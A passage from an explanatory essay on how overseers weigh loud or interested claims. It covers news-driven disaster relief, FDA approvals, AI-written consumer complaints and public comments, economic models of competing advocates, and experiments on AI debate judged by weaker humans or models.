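The researchers' fuller calculation is that news coverage raises the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Using the Olympics alone, the estimate is an impossible 110 points, which shows how imprecise these figures are. They also apply only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening. The Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004, for example, was certain to receive aid with or without television coverage. Across all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more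 than 16 points.

Eisensee and Strömberg also express the effect in deaths. In their estimates, each additional minute of competing news lowers the chance of relief by 0.78 percentage points, while multiplying the death toll by e (about 2.7) raises it by 4.42 points. The busiest and quietest news periods differed by 9.77 minutes. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster in the busiest period therefore needed

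e^(0.78 × 9.77 / 4.42) ≈ 5.6

times as many deaths as one in the quietest. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many as one at another time.

Big news events might have distracted officials rather than keeping disasters off television. To check this, the researchers left out the four most political Olympics and, in a separate test, the third of disasters that faced the most competing news each year. Neither change altered the main estimates much, though the second made them less precise. The study measures only whether a disaster received relief, not how much. For most of the period, a declaration released no more than $25,000, although larger sums could follow.

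News coverage also favours some victims over others. The networks covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 percent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. For the same chance of coverage, a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano. Yet 30 percent of droughts received relief, compared with 21 percent of earthquakes, so officials were not just following the news. Eisensee and Strömberg's results suggest that droughts would have received relief even more often if television had covered them as readily as earthquakes.

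More recent coverage has a similar slant. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 123 countries and found that foreign media pay more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. They also found that coverage is strongly related to the number of deaths, so it is still a fairly useful guide to need.

Officials have a political reason to favour visible emergencies. According to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, by Healy and Malhotra, American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. The harm that preparedness prevents does not make the news. But relief can also be biased without publicity. Farkas and Kim (2025) report in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias* that flood decisions at FEMA, the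 US agency for domestic emergencies, partly reflect how closely a county is aligned with the president.

### Patients who campaigned for faster drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. It has reason to take its time, because approving a dangerous drug damages its reputation even if it quickly withdraws the drug. Patients and their families want quick approval, and some diseases have much richer and better-organised campaigners than others.

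In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had more media coverage or when its richest patient organisation was wealthier. The number of patient groups also mattered, though not proportionally. Which party controlled Congress or the presidency made no apparent difference. Carpenter controlled for many clinical factors, but he had no outside event that changed only a disease's publicity.

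In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues counted coverage of each disease in the *Washington Post* and on television at the time a firm submitted its drug, so a later approval could not have caused the coverage. They also collected data on how common and how deadly each disease was. But they expected coverage to reflect how organised patients were as well as the priorities of journalists and politicians, and did not try to separate these influences. A disease that causes severe suffering but few deaths might attract campaigners, reporters and a faster review, even if the coverage did not influence the reviewers.

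The history of AIDS drugs suggests that public pressure can fade while patients still need better treatments. Campaigning and fundraising weakened after the FDA approved the first treatment, AZT, in 1987. Later AIDS drugs were arguably better in many ways, but until 1992 the agency took longer to approve them than AZT. Some delay makes sense if a second drug works only as well as the first, because it adds less, but delay makes less sense if the second drug is better and the agency is slower only because fewer people are campaigning.

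This pattern can also look like favouritism towards rich companies. In the 2004 study of 766 drugs, the expected review time was about two years shorter for the largest firms than for the smallest. Carpenter and colleagues attributed as much as 70 percent of large firms' advantage to the agency's familiarity with firms that had submitted many drugs and its preference for the first drugs for a disease. They found no consistent evidence that political clout, measured by such things as lobbying budgets, explained the advantage. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) argues on theoretical grounds that a regulator can end up protecting larger firms even if producers have not captured it.

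Complaints also changed the agency's budget. Olson (2002) describes how AIDS activists, drug companies and other patient groups increasingly objected to reviews that took about two and a half years on average. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that made companies pay fees towards reviews, and it expected the FDA to work faster in return. More staff appear to speed up reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff, and that the amount of money for staff mattered much more than its source. Patients who do not campaign can also benefit when pressure leads to funding for more reviewers, but pressure to review one drug first may only delay other drugs.

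But the law also brought deadlines, and drugs that the agency approved just before one were up to seven times as likely as others to receive a "black box" warning about serious risks, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). These drugs were no more likely to be the first of their kind or to treat conditions with urgent demand, which suggests that haste was to blame rather than the type of drug. The campaigners had been right that reviews were slow, but Congress could not learn from their complaints how much faster the agency could safely go.

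### Whom officials hear from

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get better access to officials. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. The members were campaign donors, but the organisation told only a random selection of the offices, and described the members to the rest as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office had been told the members were donors.

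In Cotton's model, a contribution can show that a proposal is good, because a group pays more to have a better proposal examined. The donors in the experiment had given to campaigns in general, so their donations were little evidence of the bill's quality. The experiment is strong evidence that money affects access. It does not show how officials then acted, and an official might listen to a donor and still vote as she had intended.

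Officials can also misjudge what the public wants. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state politicians to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. The researchers suggest that this may be because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican ones. A legislator could correct for this only if she knew how often each side contacted her.

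Later work supports the finding but makes the explanation less certain. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and most thought voters were more conservative than they really were (*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*). Letters from American Republicans cannot explain that result. Conservatives in those countries may also contact politicians more often, or something other than contact may be misleading politicians everywhere.

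Before US federal agencies issue most regulations, they publish a draft and invite comments. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes agencies made to more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses requested, but not in the direction other commenters requested. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

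*Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (Golden, 1998) had reached a different conclusion from a smaller sample of 11 rules. It found that businesses often dominated the comments but did not have undue influence, and that agencies listened most to people who supported what the agencies already wanted to do. That explanation is hard to rule out in the larger study, because an agency that already wanted to relax a rule would seem to be obeying the businesses that asked it to. Businesses may also send better evidence, such as figures on what a rule would cost them, in which case the agency would be right to give their comments more weight. Both studies date from well before anyone could use AI to write comments in bulk.

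### Did loudness track need?

These cases differ in whether the louder claims were also the ones that most deserved attention.

| Case | What made some claims louder | Did loudness track need? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals about Chinese factories | Volunteers complained about confirmed violations | Yes |
| Likes on those appeals | Researchers bought likes for a random half | No |
| Foreign disasters | There was little other news | No |
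| Meetings with congressional offices | The office knew it would be meeting donors | No |
| State politicians' view of public opinion | Some citizens contacted them more often | Probably not, but the effect of contact is unproven |
| Drug reviews | The disease had more coverage or richer patient groups | Cannot tell |
| Comments on federal rules | Businesses made up more of the commenters | Cannot tell |

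The bought likes did little harm because every post was true and the regulators had been too lenient with all the plants, so an extra inspection was likely to be worthwhile at any of them. Aid officials had no such margin for error, because if they overlooked a storm that the evening news didn't cover, its victims went without help that similar victims had received a year earlier.

The three clearest "no" answers come from the studies with the strongest methods, and the methods help explain the answers. To show that publicity or money affects officials, researchers look for or create variation in it that is unrelated to need. Such studies can prove that officials respond to loudness, but not how often loudness and need go together in ordinary life, where deadlier disasters do get more coverage. An official who follows the news will therefore do better than one who picks disasters at random,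 but worse than one who looks up the death tolls.

The Chinese monitoring data could help measure that ordinary connection. During the experiment, citizens outside it filed 5,478 complaints about violations at monitored plants. Comparing those complaints with the verified readings would show how much more often people complain about plants that have broken the limits than about plants that have not. A regulator needs this likelihood ratio to decide how much weight to give a complaint.

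## What happens when loud messages become almost free to produce?

The benefits overseer found 16 wrong denials among 24 complaints because applicants whom the office had rightly refused seldom took the trouble to complain. If a language model writes the letters and these applicants complain as readily as the wrongly refused ones, only 16 of 80 complaints are justified. That is 20 percent, the same share as among all the files, so a complaint is no longer evidence of a wrong denial.

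Easier writing could also help her, because wronged applicants who used to stay silent when letters were hard to write might now complain. Suppose all 20 of the wronged now complain, and the complaint rate among the rightly denied only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. The table shows how many errors she would find on average if she opened the files with complaints first and then others at random.

| | Complaints | Justified | Errors found in 24 files | Errors found in 36 files |
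|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Everyone complains at the same rate | 80 | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Cheap letters mostly help the wronged | 36 | 20 | 13 | 20 |

In the last row, 56 percent of complaints are justified instead of 67 percent, so each complaint is weaker evidence than before. The overseer does worse if she has time for only 24 files and better if she has time for 36.

### Tailored job applications

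On Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small online jobs, applicants name a price and write a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and their 2.7 million applications. They measured an applicant's effort as the time from first clicking on the job post to applying, leaving out times under four seconds or over 12 minutes. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that time averaged about a minute and a half.

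To measure how well workers tailored their proposals, the researchers had a language model score each one on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The five questions about tailoring counted double. A proposal scored zero on those five if it was almost identical to another by the same worker.

Before ChatGPT, workers wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, and those who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers appear to have known this. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $149.

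From late March 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85, 42 percent less than before. Among workers who got the job, a tailored proposal no longer predicted success. When workers used the site's own AI writing tool, the proposals they spent longer on were less tailored. Employers may therefore still have been paying something for tailoring after it had stopped being informative.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if proposals took no effort to write and carried no information, and nothing else about the market changed. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tend to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile, so they lose out when applicants compete mainly on price. Average wages would fall by 5 percent. Workers as a group would be 4 percent worse off, even after counting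 the effort they save on proposals. Employers would be slightly better off, by less than 1 percent, because lower wages would make up for worse hires.

These estimates depend on how the model measures ability. It infers ability from how much effort each worker put into his proposals, on the assumption that effort comes more easily to able workers, and it has no separate test of their coding. An overseer could also lose more than these employers would, because she gets no discount to offset opening the wrong file.

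Readers do not always allow for the possibility that a message took little effort to write. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people to imagine receiving an email and give their impressions of the sender. Participants thought worse of the sender if they knew AI had written the message. If nobody mentioned AI, they judged him almost exactly as they would if they knew he had written it himself, although 46 percent of them had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Their impressions were still too favourable when they were reminded that he might have used AI. The employers on Freelancer.com had money at stake and could see how their hires turned out, which may explain why they became more sceptical.

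### Six million complaints

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting agencies to the companies, which decide whether to offer relief. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit or consumer reporting accounted for 88 percent of the 2025 complaints. The rise appears to have continued. News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) found in November that complaints were up and fewer consumers were getting relief.

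In June 2026 the CFPB blamed the increase in complaints on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that can act for a consumer, among other causes. AI cannot be the whole explanation, because complaints had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Many complaints are also copied from templates, which doesn't require a language model. According to Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, 59.3 percent of the complaint texts that the CFPB published from 2025 matched another word for word, up from 3.2 percent in 2015.

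It is also unclear how many of the new complaints are unjustified. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but one credit reporting agency made more than 90 percent of those returns. The three nationwide agencies closed 2.1 million complaints with relief other than money, such as a corrected credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Many of those consumers may have had valid complaints. But companies defined such relief differently, and the CFPB says that some businesses try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. If an agency deletes an accurate record to close a complaint, the deletion also counts as relief.

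### Do AI-written complaints win more often?

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined more than 1.1 million CFPB complaints from 2015 to 2024. AI-detection software flagged almost none before ChatGPT's release and 9.8 percent by March 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) used a different detection method and estimated that the share had reached 17.7 percent by August 2024.

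After ChatGPT came out, companies offered relief for 49.3 percent of the complaints that AI probably wrote and 39.9 percent of those that people probably wrote. The people who used AI may have differed in other ways. To account for this, Shin and colleagues used internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home, two features of a consumer's area that predicted AI use but had not predicted relief before ChatGPT. On this basis, they estimate that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

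That estimate could still be wrong if those areas changed in some other way after 2022, such as credit repair firms recruiting more customers there. So the researchers also ran three experiments with 1,010 participants. In the first two, participants read real complaints, either in their original form or edited by ChatGPT to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their likelihood of offering compensation about 0.3 points higher for the edited versions. In the third experiment, the edited complaints were the same length as the originals, and the difference was 0.17 points.

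For comparison, participants in a pilot study rated complaints that had won money about 0.5 points higher than complaints that had not. Better wording thus raised ratings by more than half that difference, though the two studies used different complaints.

Shin and colleagues interpret their results favourably, suggesting that the language model may have helped people with good cases who could not write well to get a hearing. Other things equal, consumers who used AI would have been less likely than others to win relief without it, and early use was highest in areas where more people spoke another language at home.

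This interpretation fits complaints better than job applications. A freelancer who reads a job post closely and answers it in detail shows some of the care the employer wants to buy. How well a bank customer writes is little evidence of whether the bank overcharged her, so a company that favoured well-written complaints was making a mistake that AI helps to correct. But the effort of writing also deterred some people who had no case. The study cannot show how many of them AI brought in, or whether the extra relief went to people who deserved it, because it measures only companies' decisions. The advantage of polished writing may also shrink as unpolished complaints become rare.

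### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in the Los Angeles area. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda draw a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through a single advocacy platform, CiviClick. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

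Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which republishes a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, attributes the emails to AI. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, but its chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

The district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether the emails were theirs. Five replied. Two said yes, and three said they knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample was probably not random, since people surprised by the question may be more likely to answer it, or may think it is a scam and ignore it. The district called the result inconclusive. Its staff found other reasons for suspicion, including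 several messages that were sent from one CiviClick address but appeared to come from different people.

Nobody has shown that the emails changed the vote. Insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly had an influence, and the consultant who hired CiviClick said they "made a massive difference", but he makes his living from such campaigns. The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost.

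The emails would have been weak evidence of public opinion even if every sender was genuine. CiviClick's chief executive said the firm had approached more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. About 20,000 messages from that many people is a response rate of roughly 4 percent. To learn what residents thought, the board would have needed to know how many people had ignored the invitation.

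### A counter that anyone could turn

For some federal regulations, an advocate could increase the apparent number of comments without writing any. Until September 2026, the comment form on regulations.gov, the US government's main website for public comments, let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented. The site added that number, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land management proposal. The count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

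Journalists had relied on these counts. They reported that about 500,000 people had commented on proposed changes to the rules for federal grants. The site showed 496,606 comments on the changes but had posted only 164,654. That is still a large response, but news readers would have thought it was three times as large.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4 and relabelled the count on September 10. It did not correct the old figures, so a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft is still listed with 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that someone inflated that number, but they can think of no other explanation. In their random sample of 300 proposed rules, most counts closely matched the number of posted comments. Some gaps are innocent, because agencies may post only one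 copy of a form letter that thousands of people sent.

### Ignoring the numbers

An overseer could ignore how many people write. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the law on federal rulemaking does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments, and that large totals can hide the few comments that would improve a rule. Published comments on proposed rules rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, and a small number of proposals drew much of the total. Most of this period preceded the wide use of language models.

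An agency can reasonably ignore volume when thousands of people make the same argument about one rule, because it needs to answer the argument only once. The benefits overseer cannot, because her 80 complaints concern 80 different files and she has to decide which to open. Elected board members may also find it hard to ignore a number that voters and reporters can see.

Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reports that the CFPB will stop publishing consumers' own accounts because they give only one side. Advocates will then get less publicity from filing thousands of copies. The change also prevents outsiders from studying new complaints as Shin and colleagues did, or from discovering that more than half of them are copies.

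### Asking who is writing

The CFPB now requires people who open an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and a check that each commenter is human, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. A check like this could stop a campaign from using people's names without their knowledge, and would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands.

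Checking senders' phone numbers would not restore the effort that writing used to take, because the applicants whom the benefits office rightly refused are also real people with phone numbers. If the check turned away the same share of justified and unjustified complaints, the overseer would have fewer letters to read, but still only 20 percent of them would be justified.

Checks can also turn away people with genuine complaints. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports concern that limiting the number of complaints from one internet address would block people who file from libraries, housing shelters and legal aid offices. Older people, who often share devices or need help to file, may struggle with digital verification. According to the favourable account of AI-written complaints, these people are among those who would benefit from them.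 None of these reports measures how many false messages a check stops or how many genuine ones it deters, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

A bill in California, SB 1159, would instead let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. An agency would first have to identify them, and the South Coast district still cannot say whether AI wrote any of the 20,000 emails it received. Depending on how agencies applied it, the rule could also exclude a resident who used AI to express her own opinion in better English.

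### Having AI read the messages

An overseer who receives too many messages to read can have AI sort or summarise them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation uses it to categorise comments and detect their tone. Former officials warn that courts could overturn the resulting rules, because agencies must give reasons for their decisions and usually cannot explain how an AI system reached its conclusions.

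Summaries may also favour people who write in a certain way. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested a related task, in which three AI systems read CFPB complaints and chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Language models had rewritten each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers who differed in age, education, social status and location, with instructions to keep every fact. Complaints in styles that suggested older, college-educated or higher-status writers did slightly better, but payment rates never differed by more than half a percentage point on the complaints held back for the final test. All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in the facts as to changes in style.

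Individual decisions were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint led to different payment decisions 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the system decided. This removed about nine tenths of the gaps by education and status for one model, but it reversed two of the gaps for another and did not make individual decisions more stable.

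These results do not show that polish influences AI readers less than it influences people, because Priest compared AI-written versions with one another, and Shin and colleagues compared edited complaints with the originals. The systems also responded to facts they could not check. In one test, Priest strengthened complaints by adding a documented bank error and a loss in dollars. A dishonest complainant could add the same details, and would gain far more from them than from better grammar.

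Even an accurate summary cannot make up for messages that carry little information. Software that correctly classified the South Coast emails would have shown the board that more than 20,000 opposed the rules. AI would be more useful to the benefits overseer if it read all 80 complaints and picked out details she could check, such as a missing payslip or a quarter of earnings the agency had overlooked. Applicants with no case could also invent such details, but the wage records would contradict them.

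## Does hearing opposing advocates lead to better judgments?

The benefits overseer could catch an applicant's invented detail by comparing it with wage records. Without such records, she may still be able to ask the applicant's former employer, who knows what happened and wants the opposite result. Courts work this way, as do regulators who invite a firm and its critics to the same hearing. The method works very well when both sides can prove what they know, but is much less reliable otherwise.

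### When both sides can prove their facts

Take again the advocate with a document proving what share of a disputed claim the overseer should pay, where the ten figures from 0.1 to 1.0 are equally likely. A suspicious overseer could make him disclose it by treating silence as an admission. A naive overseer instead pays what the document proves if she sees it, and the average, 0.55, if she does not. The advocate then hides every figure of 0.5 or less, and in those cases she overpays by 0.25 on average.

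Now suppose the party who has to pay also holds a copy. He shows it whenever the figure is below 0.55, and the claimant shows it whenever the figure is above. The naive overseer always awards the right share, because whichever party a mistake would hurt can prove the true figure. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated, well-informed overseer may reach the right decision without this competition. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or ill-informed overseer, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

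For example, two builders competing for a bridge contract will point out the flaws in each other's designs, but neither will mention that the town does not need a bridge, because both want one to be built.

Both sides also need access to the evidence. Suppose the company that has to pay always has the document, while the worker claiming the money has it only half the time. In cases where the worker should get a share above 0.55, the right share averages 0.8, but the naive overseer pays only 0.675 on average because half of these workers cannot prove their case. She therefore still favours the company after hearing both sides.

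### Paying people to look for evidence

Often someone still has to find the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that an overseer may get more evidence by paying two people to argue opposite sides than by paying one neutral investigator to look into both.

Suppose a regulator can raise a charge, lower it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to raise it succeeds half the time, and so does a separate search for reasons to lower it. If both searches succeed or both fail, she leaves the charge alone. She cannot see how hard anyone searches, so she can only tie the searchers' pay to her final decision.

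If she pays a single investigator a bonus for any change to the charge, he has no reason to do the second search, because the charge changes half the time whether he searches on one side or both. After two searches, it changes only if exactly one succeeds. A bonus for leaving the charge alone is worse, because he can earn it by doing nothing. In this example, no combination of bonuses for the three results gives him a reason to do the second search. If he searches on only one side, her decision has a 50% chance of matching the one she would have made after both searches.

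Suppose she hires two advocates instead. The first earns 10 if the charge goes up, 5 if it stays the same and nothing if it goes down, and the second earns the reverse. Whatever the second advocate finds, evidence from the first moves the result one step in his favour, which is worth 5 to him. A search is therefore worth 2.5 to him on average, and he will search if it costs him less than that. The same is true of the second advocate, so both search.

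Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) note in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that the argument assumes the overseer can commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Most advocates who approach an overseer work for someone else, and she does not control what they earn by winning. If she could inspect an investigator's work or trust his conscience, she could also pay him a salary to search for evidence on both sides.

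### Comparing claims that nobody can prove

Two informed advocates can help an overseer even if neither can prove anything, because she can compare what they tell her. Suppose both advocates know the right figure, which is between 0 and 1. The claimant wants her to choose a figure 0.05 above it, and the payer wants one 0.05 below it. They report simultaneously, and if they agree, she believes them. To keep them honest, she must respond to disagreement in a way that doesn't reward whichever one lied.

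If the claimant reports 0.45 and the payer reports 0.40, the overseer can deter both from lying by choosing 0.50. If the claimant is lying, the truth is 0.40, and he would gain only if she chose a figure between 0.40 and 0.50. If the payer is lying, the truth is 0.45, and he would gain only if she chose a figure between 0.35 and 0.45. In equilibrium, both tell the truth and she learns the exact figure, whereas a single advocate with the same bias could tell her only which of three ranges it falls in.

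But choosing 0.50 is a strange response to claims of 0.40 and 0.45. If honest advocates sometimes made small errors, she would often have to choose a figure that neither believed. Larger biases cause a worse problem. If the claimant wanted 0.3 too much and the payer 0.3 too little, and they reported 0.50 and 0.45, every choice from 0 to 1 would reward one of the two possible liars.

If both advocates want a higher figure, the overseer can believe the lower report. As long as one advocate is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating. This stops working if they can agree beforehand to exaggerate by the same amount.

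Krishna and Morgan showed in 2001 that when two experts speak one after the other, consulting the second always helps if their biases are opposed but never if they are biased in the same direction. When the biases are opposed, allowing rebuttals may also reveal the whole truth.

An overseer who has several things to decide can almost always get two advocates to reveal everything they know, however much their interests conflict with hers. Battaglini (2002) proved this in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give the example of a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military.

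Suppose the best division is 40 for education, 30 for the military and 30 for healthcare, while the left-wing analyst would like 50, 25 and 25. The policymaker asks the left-wing analyst only how much the military should get, asks the right-wing analyst only about education, and gives healthcare the rest. The left-wing analyst cannot increase spending on education, and with education fixed at 40, he and the policymaker both want the other 60 split equally between the military and healthcare. He therefore tells the truth, and the right-wing analyst does so for the same reason.

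Ambrus and Takahashi's paper is mainly about how this can fail. Suppose the best division is 60 for education, 35 for the military and 5 for healthcare, and the right-wing analyst claims that education needs 70. The two reports now add up to 105, and healthcare spending cannot be negative, so the policymaker knows that someone has lied, but not who. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if the analysts' biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no set of responses would always deter both from lying.

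She also needs to know what each analyst wants in order to ask him the right question. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, find that full revelation can occur even when the overseer is unsure of the direction and size of each adviser's bias.

### One source or two?

Advocates can make many false claims, but bigger ones are often riskier. An expert can shade a forecast at little risk, but an outrageous forecast may ruin his reputation. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, models two opposed advocates who know the truth and lose more by telling bigger lies, before an overseer who must say yes or no. In some equilibria she always decides correctly, but Vaccari considers them implausible because, like the jump to 0.50 above, they depend on abrupt changes in what she believes. In the equilibria he finds more plausible,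 the advocates always tell the truth if one option is much better than the other, but sometimes lie in closer cases.

Earlier work by Shin showed that if the parties to a court case can prove their claims, hearing two opponents is always better than having the judge investigate for herself. Vaccari shows that if the parties can misreport at some loss to themselves, the judge's own investigation may be better.

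A second source may also be unnecessary if the overseer is sceptical enough of the first. Suppose a project's value to the public is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Its promoter gains 6 if she approves it, and loses 1 for each unit by which he overstates its value. If she approves every project with a claimed value of at least 3, he will claim 3 for all those worth between −3 and 3, and half of these are harmful. If she requires a claim of at least 6, he would have to overstate a harmful project's value by more than 6, which would lose him more than he gains. He still gains by claiming 6 for any good project worth less than that, so she approves every good project and no harmful ones.

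Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, find that adding an opponent does not always help. Whether it helps depends on which equilibrium the overseer would be in without the opponent, so they use the same rule to choose among equilibria whether there are one or two sources. Under that rule, a second source with the opposite bias improves her decisions if lying is hard enough for him, because he then rarely misleads her but still limits how much the first source can. If he can lie easily, he may persuade her to reject good projects.

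Decisions that are better for the overseer can still leave the parties as a whole worse off. If a project would make the public worse off by 1 and the promoter better off by 6, an overseer acting for the public is right to refuse it. But approving it would produce a larger total gain, unless its opponents would also lose a lot.

A policymaker should sometimes listen to only one of two competing experts. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and two experts who each commit in advance to a way of testing it. Each expert is probably biased in favour of the policy but has some chance, say 10 percent, of sharing the policymaker's goals.

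If the policymaker hears both experts, there is an equilibrium in which biased experts always recommend the policy. She then adopts a harmful policy unless at least one expert is unbiased, so she is right 50 + ½ × 19 = 59.5 percent of the time. If she announces that she will hear only the expert with the more informative test, she is always right. Each expert wants to be the one she hears, because the other might want something different, so they offer more and more informative tests until the test reveals everything. If the experts were certain to want the same thing, neither would have a reason to offer a more informative test than the other. The policymaker also has to be able to judge the tests, as the judge could in the prosecutor example.

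The two sides rarely have the same resources. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's contest, the side with the better case usually lost when its opponent had four times as much at stake. Even a fair contest helps an overseer only if she can tell which side has answered the other. Experiments with AI systems have tested whether a judge who knows less than both debaters can do this.

### AI debaters and weaker judges

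In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question before a human judge who knew less than either. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, and it was less reliable when the judge had the same material.

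In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debaters that argue against their own views. They asked four language models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed consistent when the wording changed. The models then debated with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their original view. However, when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

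The debaters did better when arguing for their own views, but this is only weak evidence that truth has an advantage. The questions had no agreed answers, and the debaters may have done better because the judge already shared their views. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it, and did so about 85 percent of the time when the debaters spoke simultaneously. When they took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second.

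In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people recruited online about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. In the main version, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

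Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. Other participants heard from a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, and their accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent. The first group's low starting point may exaggerate the benefit, because people who had been unlucky in their first guesses would probably have done better the second time without any help. But luck is less likely to explain the whole improvement, because a group that started at 52 percent reached 63 percent after reading a debate, although that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

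Participants had some idea of when to trust their own judgment. Across the two groups, 61 percent of answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74 percent among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining individual answers into small-group votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65 percent. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve participants' answers further.

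The researchers also had language models judge the debates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 |
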